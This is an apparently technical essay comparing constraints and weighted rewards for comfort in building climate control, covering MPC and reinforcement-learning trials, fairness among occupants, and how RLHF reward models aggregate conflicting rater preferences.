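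| Budget per step (K h) | Budget per day (K h) | Measured violation per day (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 0.030 | 2.88 | 2.67 |
| 0.050 | 4.80 | 2.73 |

The first two runs came close to their budgets without exceeding them, even though someone opened a window during the second. The third run used little more than half of its budget because the weather was mild and the house needed almost no heating for the last three days. For comparison, Shi and Jones ran ordinary MPC with three slack weights, for two days each. The average violation ranged from 0.0057 to 0.0537 K h per step, and the household could not have predicted those figures from the weights.

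This is good evidence that a budget can work in a real home, but it comes from one house over 18 days. The runs took place in different weather, so they don't show how much energy each budget saved. They also measure departures from a temperature band, which don't show how satisfied the residents were.

The budget's running balance has no upper limit, so a controller can save allowance in mild weather and use it in cold weather. At the end of the third run, about 12.4 K h remained unused. If a cold spell had followed, the controller could have kept the house 0.5 K below its limit, the most this trial allowed, for roughly 40 hours before using up the surplus. Starting a new balance each week would reduce this carry-over.

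Hours when the house is empty can also add to the allowance. Shi and Jones also simulated the Brussels house, where the family is home for 11 hours on a weekday and the band is much wider while they are out. If all the violations occur while the family is home, an average violation of 0.08 K over the whole weekday is about 0.17 K over the occupied hours. The designer could avoid this by averaging over occupied hours only.

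In another simulation, Shi and Jones gave two rooms separate budgets, and each room stayed close to its budget. Each person could also be given a budget, but people in one room share a temperature, so the controller may not be able to keep to every budget. In the ten-person office, the ranges that suit the people who prefer 21.5 and 26 °C are 1.5 K apart, so their violations add up to at least 1.5 K at every moment. The controller can keep to both of their budgets only if the budgets total at least 1.5 K h for each hour.

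### How a constraint leaves the room at the edge of its band

The cheapest temperature to maintain is usually at the edge of the permitted range, so for a given airflow, Chen and colleagues' MPC compares only four amounts of heat: none, the maximum, and the amounts that bring the zone exactly to its lower or upper limit. In the Swiss house, the temperature averaged between 21.6 and 21.7 °C, just above the usual lower limit, in all three budget runs, compared with 22.1 °C in an earlier run under the heat pump's own controls.

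Under a headcount constraint of 80% at every moment, the ten-person office can be kept between 21.5 and 23.0 °C. In winter, a controller that saves heat settles at 21.5 °C, which is 4.0 and 4.5 K below what the two people who like it warmest prefer. The log contains no violations because the constraint is still met. In summer, the permitted temperature that needs the least cooling is 23.0 °C, which is better for those two but still too cold.

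Operating at the edge also leaves no margin for error. If the thermostat reads 0.1 K too high, the real temperature is 21.4 °C. The two people who prefer 23 °C are also too cold, so only six of the ten are satisfied, but the controller still records eight.

The headcount constraint also rules out any per-person floor above zero. It never permits the 24.0 and 24.5 °C that the two people at the warm end need, so both are satisfied 0% of the time, and adding even a 1% floor leaves the problem with no solution.

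Requiring 80% on average instead of at every moment doesn't help. No temperature satisfies more than 80% of this office, so the average can reach 80% only if the room stays between 21.5 and 23.0 °C the whole time. The designer has to lower the target, and then the type of constraint makes a large difference:

- With a headcount constraint that applies at every moment, the requirement would have to fall to 40% before the room could ever be at 24.5 °C.
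- With an average of 70%, the room can be at 24.5 °C for a quarter of the time, which gives everyone a floor of 25%.

In winter, a controller with the second pair of requirements would hold 21.5 °C for three-quarters of the time and 24.5 °C for the rest. It would still choose the permitted temperature that needs the least heating in each case, so the temperature would usually be 1.5 K below what the people who prefer 23 °C want. To keep the temperature closer to people's preferences, a designer can narrow the permitted range or add a small penalty for distance from those preferences.

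### What fixed weights cannot do

The two people at the warm end could be satisfied half the time if the room alternated between 22.5 and 24.5 °C. A designer might hope to produce this schedule by giving those two people larger weights in the reward. Suppose, leaving energy aside for now, that each of these two adds *m* to the reward at each moment they are satisfied, and each of the other eight adds 1.

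| Room temperature (°C) | People satisfied | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 21.5 to 23.0 | The eight others | 8 |
| 24.0 | Five others and one of the two | 5 + *m* |
| 24.5 | Two others and both of the two | 2 + 2*m* |

The controller always keeps the room between 21.5 and 23.0 °C if *m* is below 3, and always at 24.5 °C if *m* is above 3. At exactly 3, all of these temperatures score 8, so alternating between them earns the same score as staying at 22.5 °C all year.

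Changing the other weights, or how discomfort depends on temperature, doesn't solve this. With any fixed weights, a schedule's average reward is the average of its days' rewards, so it can't exceed the reward of its best day, and repeating that day is always at least as good as alternating. Changes in the weather or energy prices may change the room's temperature, but not according to whose turn it is. A per-person floor of 50% does require alternation, because no single temperature can meet it.

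*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the same limit with a robot that must monitor two regions, spending at least a third of its time in each and as much of the rest as possible in another place between them. If the reward weights on the two regions are low, the robot spends too little time in at least one of them. If one region has the highest weight, the robot stays there permanently. If all three places have equal weights, every behaviour earns the same reward, including behaviour that breaks the requirements.

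Lagrangian training has the same weakness if the designer stops it and installs the final policy, because the multiplier is then a fixed weight. During training, the multiplier may rise and fall so that the requirements hold on average across many policies, even though no single policy meets them.

A policy could also choose between the two temperatures by tossing a coin each morning. This needs no memory and gives everyone at least 50% on average. But with 20 working days in a month, only 18% of months would have exactly ten warm days, and about 13% would have seven or fewer.

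Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by continuing to update the multipliers after training. They include the multipliers in the state, so the policy learns how to act for any combination of them. Once the controller is in use, each multiplier rises while its requirement is not being met and falls while the requirement is more than met.

In the office, the people at the warm end and those at the cool end could each have their own multiplier, with a floor requiring that each group be satisfied on at least 50% of days. After each day, a group's multiplier falls by 0.5 if the group was satisfied, though never below zero, and rises by 0.5 if it was not. The controller picks the temperature that suits the group with the larger multiplier, or 22.5 °C if the multipliers are equal.

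| Day | Warm-end multiplier | Cool-end multiplier | Temperature chosen (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 24.5 |

The multipliers keep track of who has had too few comfortable days. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this method meets every requirement in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward. In their simulation of a robot monitoring four regions, all 100 runs met the requirements. One assumption is that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin. No schedule in this office can exceed 50% for everyone, so the proof covers a requirement of 49% but not one of 50%.

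### Rewards that remember past treatment

A supporter of rewards could correctly reply that the problem is the lack of memory, and that a reward can have memory too. *FAIRO*, described earlier, bases part of its reward on a record of how often each person has been satisfied.

For the office, the controller could track its shortfall of warm days, which is half the number of days so far minus the number of warm days. The reward then includes a daily penalty equal to the square of the shortfall. After ten days at 22.5 °C, the shortfall is five days and the penalty is 25. If the controller alternates between warm days and days at 22.5 °C, the shortfall never exceeds half a day and the penalty never exceeds 0.25. An ordinary reward-maximising controller will therefore alternate if its state includes the shortfall and the penalty is large enough compared with the cost of energy.

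Researchers have developed general versions of this idea. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and reduces the reward when that cost exceeds its limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks the accumulated total, but adjusts the reward at each step by how much that step improved or worsened the total. This keeps the adjustment bounded, unlike an earlier method that set the reward to minus infinity once the total passed its limit.

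The designer still has to choose a weight for the penalty in the office example, but it has a different effect from the weights in the previous section. If warm days use a lot of energy, a small weight lets the controller delay them, but the squared penalty keeps growing until it outweighs the energy the next warm day would use. The weight therefore determines how long the two people wait for their warm days, but not what share of days they eventually get.

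## Choosing between a constraint and a reward

Liebeskind and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of this choice. They controlled the simulated Brussels house first with comfort weighted against energy, then with comfort as a constraint, and kept the building, weather and comfort bands the same. Earlier comparisons between learned controllers and MPC had encoded comfort in only one way for each method, so nobody could tell how much of the difference between the methods came from the encoding.

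### One house controlled both ways

The experiment used MPC and two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG. It tested the weighted form at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. Given how the study scales energy, a weight of 1 makes one kelvin-hour of discomfort count as much as 4 kWh of electricity for the whole house, so the tested weights correspond to 0.08 to 8 kWh per kelvin-hour. For the constraint, MPC used an exact penalty with a weight of 1,000, and the learners used a Lagrange multiplier capped at 100. To match that cap, Liebeskind and colleagues also trained both learners at a fixed weight of 100, or 400 kWh per kelvin-hour.

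The table gives averages over three two-week periods outside the summer.

| Controller | Form of comfort | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (K h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback control | Setpoint just above the lower limit | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | Weight of 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | Weight of 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG | Weight of 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| SAC | Weight of 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG | Weight of 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
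| MPC | Constraint | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | Constraint | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | Constraint | 2.76 | 12.7 |

Compared with a weight of 2, the constraint raised energy use by 6.8% in MPC, 33% in SAC and 30% in DDPG, and reduced violations by 33%, 43% and 11% respectively. The DDPG reduction is weak evidence because it was only 1.6 K h, while DDPG's violations varied by about 6 K h between training runs.

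Every controller left the band at times, including the three with a constraint. No controller can always meet the constraint in this house, so both methods end up using their large weights of 1,000 and 100. Liebeskind and colleagues therefore conclude that the constraint acts as a large weight. The results for the learners with a fixed weight of 100 support this conclusion. DDPG used 2.5% more energy at that weight than with the constraint, which is less than the variation between runs.

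The match is looser for SAC. At a weight of 100, it used about 10% more energy than with the constraint and had half the violations. Tuning may explain some of this. Liebeskind and colleagues tuned the weighted learners on the sum of energy use and weighted violation. For the constrained learners, they chose the settings with the lowest energy use among trials with no more violation than the ordinary feedback controller, a lenient limit. The tuning therefore let the constrained learners give up some comfort to save energy.

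The last few kelvin-hours took far more energy to avoid than the others. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one more kelvin-hour took 0.08 to 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Replacing a weight of 2 with the constraint took 13 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided in MPC, 25 in SAC and 75 in DDPG. A 1,500 W portable heater could run for more than eight hours on 13 kWh.

Very low weights also failed, because the best score then came from not heating at all, which left the house about 7 K below the band on average. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 reduced the learners' violations by a factor of about seven and increased their energy use by only 5 to 9%. In this house, a well-chosen weight provides most of the comfort that a constraint would.

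Liebeskind and colleagues also conclude that the form and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm does. That holds at a weight of 2, where the three algorithms differ by at most 2%. Among the constrained controllers, though, the learners used 20 to 22% more energy than MPC and had more violations. A designer who wants a constraint and has a good model of the building therefore has a reason to prefer MPC. The comparison somewhat favours MPC, because only MPC received exact forecasts of the heat from people and appliances.

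The study covers one house in one climate, with heating only. All the forecasts were exact, but forecast errors might affect one form more than the other. The designers set the comfort band, drawing its width at random for each run, and did not model individual occupants' preferences. The results therefore show how much energy it takes to hold a temperature band, but not whether occupants would be satisfied.

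### An office with an afternoon price peak

A Purdue University study is more favourable to constraints. In *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, Sanchez and Cai (2025) simulated a 100 m² office in summer. Electricity cost about 22 cents per kWh from noon to 6 pm and 8 cents at other times, so a controller could save money by cooling the room in the morning and letting it warm in the afternoon. The comfort band was 21.5 to 23.5 °C while people were there.

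Their constrained learner used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which needs no multiplier. At each update, CPO chooses the small policy change that most improves the reward while keeping predicted violations within the limit. If no small change would meet the limit, it ignores the reward and only reduces violations. The weighted learners used PPO and TRPO.

The table compares costs with those of a controller that minimises energy use. Violations are totals for a month, converted to kelvin-hours.

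| Learner | Form of comfort | Cost saving | Violation (K h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weight of 0.01 | 26.2% | 38.9 |
| PPO | Weight of 0.1 | 25.9% | 30.4 |
| PPO | Weight of 1 | 9.0% | 1.4 |
| PPO | Weight of 10 | 8.4% | 0.1 |
| CPO, neural network | Constraint | 12.3% | 1.1 |
| CPO, linear policy | Constraint | 16.1% | 0.3 |

PPO either saved a lot of money but let the room leave the comfort band, or kept the room in the band but saved much less. TRPO also switched between these two outcomes when the weight changed between 0.1 and 1. Sanchez and Cai then tried ten PPO weights in that interval, with ten training runs for each, and none had as few violations as CPO. A better balance was possible, since MPC with a perfect model saved 22.5% without any violations.

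The 16.1% cost saving overstates the constraint's benefit because it comes from a linear policy, while all the weighted learners used neural networks. When both used neural networks, the constraint saved 12.3% and the nearest weight saved 9.0%, at similar levels of violation. The linear policy reduced cost but used 30% more electricity than the energy-minimising controller, most of it presumably at the cheaper rate, so a designer who wants to reduce energy use would have little reason to adopt it.

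The shape of the trade-off may explain why weights worked smoothly in the Brussels house and badly here. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which no weight finds the best permitted answer. The task is to choose *x* between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos *x* while keeping sin *x* within a limit below 1. The answer is the *x* at which sin *x* equals the limit. Minimising cos *x* + *c* × sin *x* instead never finds it, because any weight *c* below 1 gives π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives 0, which lowers sin *x* far more than necessary.

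That is probably not what happened in the simulated office. Its thermal model is linear, and Ramirez and colleagues show that a suitable weight does recover the constrained answer in simpler, convex problems like this one. Training is a more likely cause. Liebeskind and colleagues ran a separate search of 128 trials for every weight, while Sanchez and Cai describe no comparable search. In practice, a weight may work as well as a constraint but take much more tuning.

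### Trials in real rooms

Field trials tend to compare whole controllers, which differ in more than whether they treat comfort as a constraint or a reward. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested MPC and a learned controller for about a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 am and 20 °C at other times.

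Both controllers penalized each degree of deviation from those temperatures. Every 12 hours, MPC reset its penalty to the lowest value that it predicted would keep average PPD below 10%, then multiplied that value by 1.1 for the day and 0.2 for the night. This penalty works much like a Lagrange multiplier, a weight adjusted to meet a limit. The learned controller used a fixed penalty of $3 per degree-hour, the cost of 20 kWh at the local electricity rate.

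| | No added controller | MPC | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving, adjusted for weather | | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Saving after also adjusting for indoor temperature | | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Average PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The two controllers' savings differ by well within the margin of error, and both controllers achieved much of their savings by keeping the house colder. Mulayim and colleagues describe comfort under MPC as acceptable. Under the learned controller, the occupants reported discomfort three times, once on the second day and twice around the middle of the month.

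The learned controller did not act directly on the $3 price, although the equivalent of 20 kWh per degree-hour seems high enough to protect comfort. It planned with a separate internal cost function, learned by imitating the old thermostat, and the price only influenced how that function changed each day. The function's weight on temperature began near zero. The trial is therefore better evidence about the difference between a stated price and the one a controller acts on than about constraints. The two controllers also ran in different winters, and only the learned one kept updating its model of the house.

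*Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) tested a weighted reward in a laboratory office in California, with heated mannequins in place of people. The reward penalized each hour spent one degree outside the comfort band as much as 10 kWh of energy use. On mild days the learner used 16.8% less energy than a rule-based controller. On a hot day it left the chilled water too warm to cool the room, and a simple safety rule outside the learner had to correct this after an hour. The weight was large enough to make proper cooling worthwhile, so the problem was probably that the learner had seldom encountered such heat in training, which a larger weight would not have fixed.

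### Six questions about each requirement

These experiments show roughly what a designer gives up with each form, but not which form suits a given requirement. Most buildings have several requirements, and a designer can ask the following questions about each one separately.

| Question | Reason for a constraint | Reason for a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Can gains elsewhere make up for a shortfall? | No | Yes |
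| Where does the threshold come from? | Evidence of harm | A judgement that would change with the energy bill |
| Can the controller always meet it? | Yes, or people have agreed what gives way | No, and nobody has agreed |
| How accurate is the measurement? | Errors are small compared with the margin | Errors are large |
| Whose claim is it? | Each person's | The group's |
| Who sets the price of a shortfall? | Someone who does not bear it | People who bear it, or who can see it and object |

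The answers can conflict. For example, an occupant may have a strong personal claim to warmth that the controller can't measure well, so using the table still requires judgement.

### Gains that make up for a loss

A reward adds comfort and energy costs into one total, so a warm afternoon can make up for a cold morning, one person's comfort can make up for another's discomfort, and a lower bill can make up for both. This is often fair enough for mild discomfort, since someone who is slightly cool on Monday and comfortable for the rest of the week has lost very little. It works badly for someone who gets ill from the cold, because their colleagues' comfort does nothing to undo the illness. It also works badly when the gain goes to somebody else, as when an employer saves on energy while employees sit in the cold.

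However, people accept compensation for most losses at some rate, and a constraint can be wasteful because it sets no such rate. The constrained DDPG controller used 75 kWh to avoid being one degree too cool for an hour, which few families would knowingly do when they could put on a jumper. Constraints are therefore best kept for the few serious losses.

### Where the threshold comes from

A constraint needs a limit that someone can justify without appealing to energy costs. The World Health Organization's 2018 housing and health guidelines provide one for homes by proposing 18 °C as a safe indoor temperature for the general population during the cold season in temperate and colder climates. They note that older people, children and people with chronic illnesses may need a higher temperature. Comfort limits have a weaker basis. ASHRAE's 80% target, for example, depends partly on an allowance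 set at a round number.

One way to choose between a constraint and a reward is to ask whether the designer would lower the comfort threshold if electricity doubled in price. If so, the threshold is a preference, and a weight in the reward describes it better.

Health thresholds also involve trade-offs. The WHO calls 18 °C both safe and well balanced, and some people will still be at risk above it. But the WHO made that trade-off once, openly, and for everybody, whereas a controller with a weighted reward would recalculate it every 15 minutes based on the current electricity price.

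A known threshold is also easier to use as a constraint. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a limit is in the same units as the outcome, so designers can reuse it in other problems. They usually have to find weights by trial and error. In one of the paper's examples, it took seven training runs to find a weight that made a neural network meet a size limit.

### What happens when the controller cannot meet it

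If the controller can't always meet a constraint, a number nobody thought hard about may determine what it does, as the multiplier's cap of 100 did in the Brussels house. Sanchez and Cai found a similar problem when they set the violation limit close to zero. Training became unstable because the learner's updates went toward reducing violations and no longer improved the cost. A small positive limit fixed this.

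The designer should therefore list the situations in which the constraint can't be met, such as a broken boiler, a cold Monday morning or two people with incompatible needs, and decide which goal to sacrifice in each. For a health limit, the controller should sacrifice energy savings first. If full power isn't enough, the people in the room need to know so that they can leave.

A constraint that the controller can violate is often mathematically equivalent to a large penalty. The constraint still has a practical advantage, because the system logs each violation as a breach that someone has to explain. Under a weighted reward, an hour that leaves occupants cold could instead be the trade-off the designer specified.

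### Measurement error

A controller with a comfort constraint tends to settle at the edge of what the constraint permits, where a small error in measuring comfort matters most. If the measure is inaccurate, the controller will use any amount of energy to satisfy the constraint as measured.

The Indiana house shows how this can happen even with a simple thermometer. When the occupants made their two later complaints, the room was at 18 °C, the temperature they had said they wanted, so a constraint of 18 °C would not have been violated. Both controllers also had a strict rule against setpoints below 17 °C, but a limit on the setpoint doesn't guarantee the room's temperature. The thermostat and the controllers also used sensors in different places.

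PPD is worse because it is calculated from PMV, which is wrong by about one point on average in real buildings. Mulayim and colleagues also used fixed values for clothing and activity, so their PPD depended only on indoor temperature. A 10% limit on it therefore limits temperature, although it is stated as a limit on dissatisfaction.

A bad measure also does harm in a reward, because the controller uses energy on comfort that nobody feels, though the measure's weight in the reward limits how much it uses. A sensible division is to constrain quantities that a cheap sensor measures well, with a margin for error, and to leave predicted satisfaction in the reward.

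### Whose claim it is

A sum or an average expresses a group aim well, such as "keep the office comfortable on the whole". But neither a sum nor a headcount constraint can guarantee claims that belong to individuals, such as "nobody should be cold every day".

The separate room budgets that Shi and Jones simulated come close to individual guarantees because each room had one occupant. With budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 K h per 15-minute step, violations averaged 0.019 and 0.049 K h, even though the rooms shared a heat pump.

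Guaranteeing comfort to each person in a shared room requires keeping a record for each one, and meeting one occupant's unusual needs can make everyone else uncomfortable. These are reasons to keep the guarantees modest and to try personal heaters and fans first, but they don't show that comfort is owed to the group rather than to each person.

### Who sets the price

Ramirez and colleagues are most persuasive about accountability. When a designer relaxes a stated limit, other people can see the change and object to it. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement just as much, but can look like routine tuning. In the Indiana house, for example, the MPC multiplied its discomfort penalty by 0.2 every night, a figure the researchers had tuned by hand. They kept the penalty low because a higher one would have discouraged heating the house before morning. It would still be hard for an occupant to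 find that number or know what it did.

Constraints can also hide a designer's decisions, such as widening the comfort band, counting "slightly dissatisfied" as satisfied, or choosing the cap on a multiplier. A designer can make a reward weight clear by publishing it in kilowatt-hours per kelvin-hour.

The choice should depend mainly on whether the people affected can check the result. Anybody can check a limit of 18 °C with a cheap thermometer. Shi and Jones's discomfort budgets are nearly as easy to understand, and the controller met them in simulation. With a budget of 0.02 K h per step, average discomfort stayed between 0.0194 and 0.0200 K h across four models of the Brussels house and with larger errors in the sensors and weather forecasts. Raising the budget to 0.05 allowed about 40 K h more discomfort over two weeks and saved around 15 kWh. A household that saw those two figures could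 decide whether the saving was worth the discomfort.

### Applying the questions to the ten-person office

The office has three kinds of requirement. Suppose it is winter, each extra degree of heating uses 1 unit of energy per hour, and heated chairs have not helped the two cold occupants enough.

| Requirement | Form | If the controller cannot meet it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 18 °C whenever anyone is in the room | Constraint at every moment | Heat at full power, warn people and let them leave |
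| Each person satisfied on at least one working day in five | Average constraint over four weeks | Report the shortfall and offer another room |
| Closeness to everyone's preferences, and low energy use | Reward with a published weight | Does not apply |

The 18 °C limit is for health and comes from guidance on homes, so the designer should check it against local workplace rules and raise it if someone in the office has a medical need for more warmth. It will rarely affect the controller during a normal working day, because the comfort terms keep the room well above it. It matters early on Monday mornings and in the evenings, when the controller might treat the building as empty. If the room falls to 16 °C over a weekend and the heating can raise it by 1 K an hour, heating has to start at least two hours before the first person arrives.

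Each person must be satisfied at least one day in five. Fixed weights can't produce this, so the controller holds the room at 24.5 °C one day a week. On the other days, a weight of 0.3 keeps it at 22.5 °C. Average satisfaction is then 72%, below the 80% target in comfort standards, so the designer should explain why to the occupants.

The result on the warm day is very sensitive to measurement error. At exactly 24.5 °C, four people are satisfied, including the two who prefer 23 °C. If the thermostat reads slightly high and the room is at 24.4 °C, the person who prefers 26 °C is too cold and the day doesn't count towards their floor. A margin of 0.2 K prevents this, but at 24.7 °C the two who prefer 23 °C are too warm, and the average for the week falls to 68%. The designer should therefore use people's votes on warm days to judge whether the floor has been met, since people's real tolerances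 don't end at an exact temperature.

The four-week period matters because, with a floor that applied to a whole year, the controller would put every warm day in the summer, when warm days lower the reward least. In winter, each hour at 24.5 °C instead of 22.5 °C uses 2 more units of energy and adds 10 K to the total distance from people's preferences. At a weight of 0.3, that lowers the reward by 5 units. In summer, the same weight keeps the room at 23.0 °C on ordinary days. Each hour of a warm day then saves 1.5 units of cooling, which reduces the net loss to 1.2 units.

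### Whether everything has a price

Some economists and engineers would object to this whole procedure because they see every requirement as a trade-off and think a constraint only hides the weights behind it. The office example partly supports this view. A designer who requires one warm day a week and refuses a second has in effect decided that the first is worth 5 units an hour and the second is not. Even the 18 °C limit involves a trade-off, because nobody would install three spare boilers to rule out the last small chance of a cold morning. If people assign weights anyway, it seems better to state them and apply them consistently.

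Decision theory supports this view by showing that a single number can represent a person's preferences if they meet certain conditions. One condition, continuity, says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some small enough chance of C is worth accepting to have A instead of B. Someone who would accept no chance of a dangerously cold room, however large the saving, violates this condition. But most people accept some chance of one by not keeping a spare boiler.

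Another condition, independence, is harder for constraints to meet. Suppose the limit is an average of 10 cold hours a month. Plan A has no cold hours and uses 100 units of energy, and plan B has 20 and uses 60. B breaks the limit, so A is better. But a coin toss between them averages 10 cold hours and 80 units, so it meets the limit with less energy than A and is better than either plan. No single reward can rank them this way, because the expected reward of the coin toss is halfway between those of A and B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that constrained problems can break both conditions.

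Always holding 22.5 °C is unfair to two people in the office and always holding 24.5 °C is unfair to six, but a schedule that mixes them may be fair to everyone. A constraint can therefore favour the mix over either temperature alone. This looks more like an advantage than a fault here, though a defender of rewards would disagree. The economist Peter Diamond made a similar objection to Harsanyi in 1967, arguing that a fair lottery can be better than giving the prize to either person outright. The usual reply is to include past treatment in the description of the outcome, so that a reward can favour taking turns. This works, as the shortfall penalty in the previous section shows, but someone has to notice the unfairness first and write it into the reward.

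The case against pricing some claims is partly moral. Putting a price on an employee's health suggests that the employer may harm them whenever energy is expensive enough, and the employee has not agreed to that. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) takes a related position in reinforcement learning, keeping the norm a controller must follow separate from the reward, which represents the controller's task.

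There is also a practical argument for constraints, which seems stronger for buildings. Every limit implies a penalty for crossing it, so the practical question is who should set that penalty and how often. In the Indiana house, the stated penalty was 20 kWh per degree-hour, but the learned controller acted on an internal penalty that began near zero. If the house had relied on the penalty alone to protect a frail occupant, there would have been no rule against setpoints below 17 °C on the second day, when the controller let the house get cold.

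## The same choices in language models trained on human ratings

Developers of language models also have to combine people's preferences, but about answers instead of temperatures. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices to score any answer, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Usually they train one reward model on all the raters' choices, which combines conflicting preferences into a single score, often without the developers having chosen a rule for combining them.

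### From choices to a reward

The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, *r*_A and *r*_B:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it gives each answer a 50% chance when the rewards are equal. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. If 80% of raters choose A, the best fit makes the formula equal 0.8, which happens when

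*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39

This number doesn't measure how much the answer matters to each rater, as an example in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Suppose 80% of them are well off and prefer answer A, which leaves out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The other 20% are poorer and prefer answer B, which explains the grant. A well-off student who gets B loses a few seconds, but a poorer student who gets A may never find out how to afford college. The fitted difference is 1.39 whether the grant is worth $50 or $5,000 to the poorer students, because they are 20% of the raters in both cases.

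As with PPD, the figure doesn't identify the people who lose out or show how badly off they are.

Real raters are not perfectly consistent, so their choices carry a little information about how much they care. Suppose that people who barely care choose their preferred answer 62% of the time, and people who care a lot choose it 99% of the time. If the 80% who prefer A barely care and the 20% who prefer B care a lot, A gets only about half the votes. Raising the stakes further for the poorer students would barely change the vote, because they already choose B 99% of the time.

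The next stage of training can make a model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. A language model that only maximises reward always gives answer A. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour, and the penalty's strength, *s*, works like a weight. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the best policy gives A with odds of 4^(1/*s*) to 1. At a strength of 1, the model gives A 80% of the time, which is a kind of turn-taking, while at 0.1 the odds of A are about a million to one.

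### How pooled choices become a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, when there are more than two answers, a reward model trained on the pooled choices of people who differ ranks the answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. Rajkumar and Agarwal found a similar connection in 2014, but they didn't consider differences between raters that the model can't see.

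An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Suppose six of ten raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other four rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
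| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although six of the ten raters prefer A to B. The fitted rewards imply that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but only 40% do. C is nobody's favourite, but including it changes the winner, because A would win if A and B were the only answers.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) calculates a share of the data above which the pooled ranking matches one group's ranking, whatever everyone else wants. In this example the share is two-thirds, so if 80% of the raters ranked the answers A, B, C, the reward model would too.

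Raters can also gain by lying. If the six who prefer A falsely rank B last, B's count falls to 40% and A wins. Choosing the median prevents this in the office because temperatures lie along a line, but answers to a question usually have no such order.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem of severity. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people only choose which of two answers they prefer, no method can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit, however many choices they make.

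### Learning a distribution of rewards

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the rewards for each answer follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the probability of a rater choosing A over B is

Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²))

A wide distribution warns the developer that the choice depends on something the reward model can't see, such as who is rating.

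Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input did not indicate which criterion applied. The researchers then checked how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful output from a language model.

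| Reward model | Comparisons used | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the bottom of its distribution cut the preference for harmful answers by more than half without making the model worse at recognising helpful ones. The method also detected a hidden factor in the mixed data. In the normal-distribution version, the answers themselves explained 53% of the variation in reward on that data, compared with 89% and 77% when the researchers used only one kind of comparison.

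The hidden difference between raters in this test was the instruction they had followed, not who they were, so the test doesn't show that the method protects a minority. The method might not help the students who need the grant. Under the formula, a single 80% share is consistent with both a difference in means of 0.84 with a combined spread of 1 and a difference of 8.4 with a spread of 10. The share also doesn't show which of the two answers people disagree about.

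### Minority raters and worst-off groups

More recent work on *pluralistic alignment*, which tries to make AI systems serve people with different values, has measured what pooling loses. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical" user who represents everybody. They compare the highest average benefit that any policy could give real users with what the trained model gives them, and call the worst-case ratio the *distortion*. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

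(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^−*β*) / (1 − *e*^−*β*)

where *β* measures how consistently people choose the answer that benefits them more. The limit is about 1.08 when *β* is 1 and 2.5 when *β* is 5. In the second case, users could get as little as 40% of the possible benefit.

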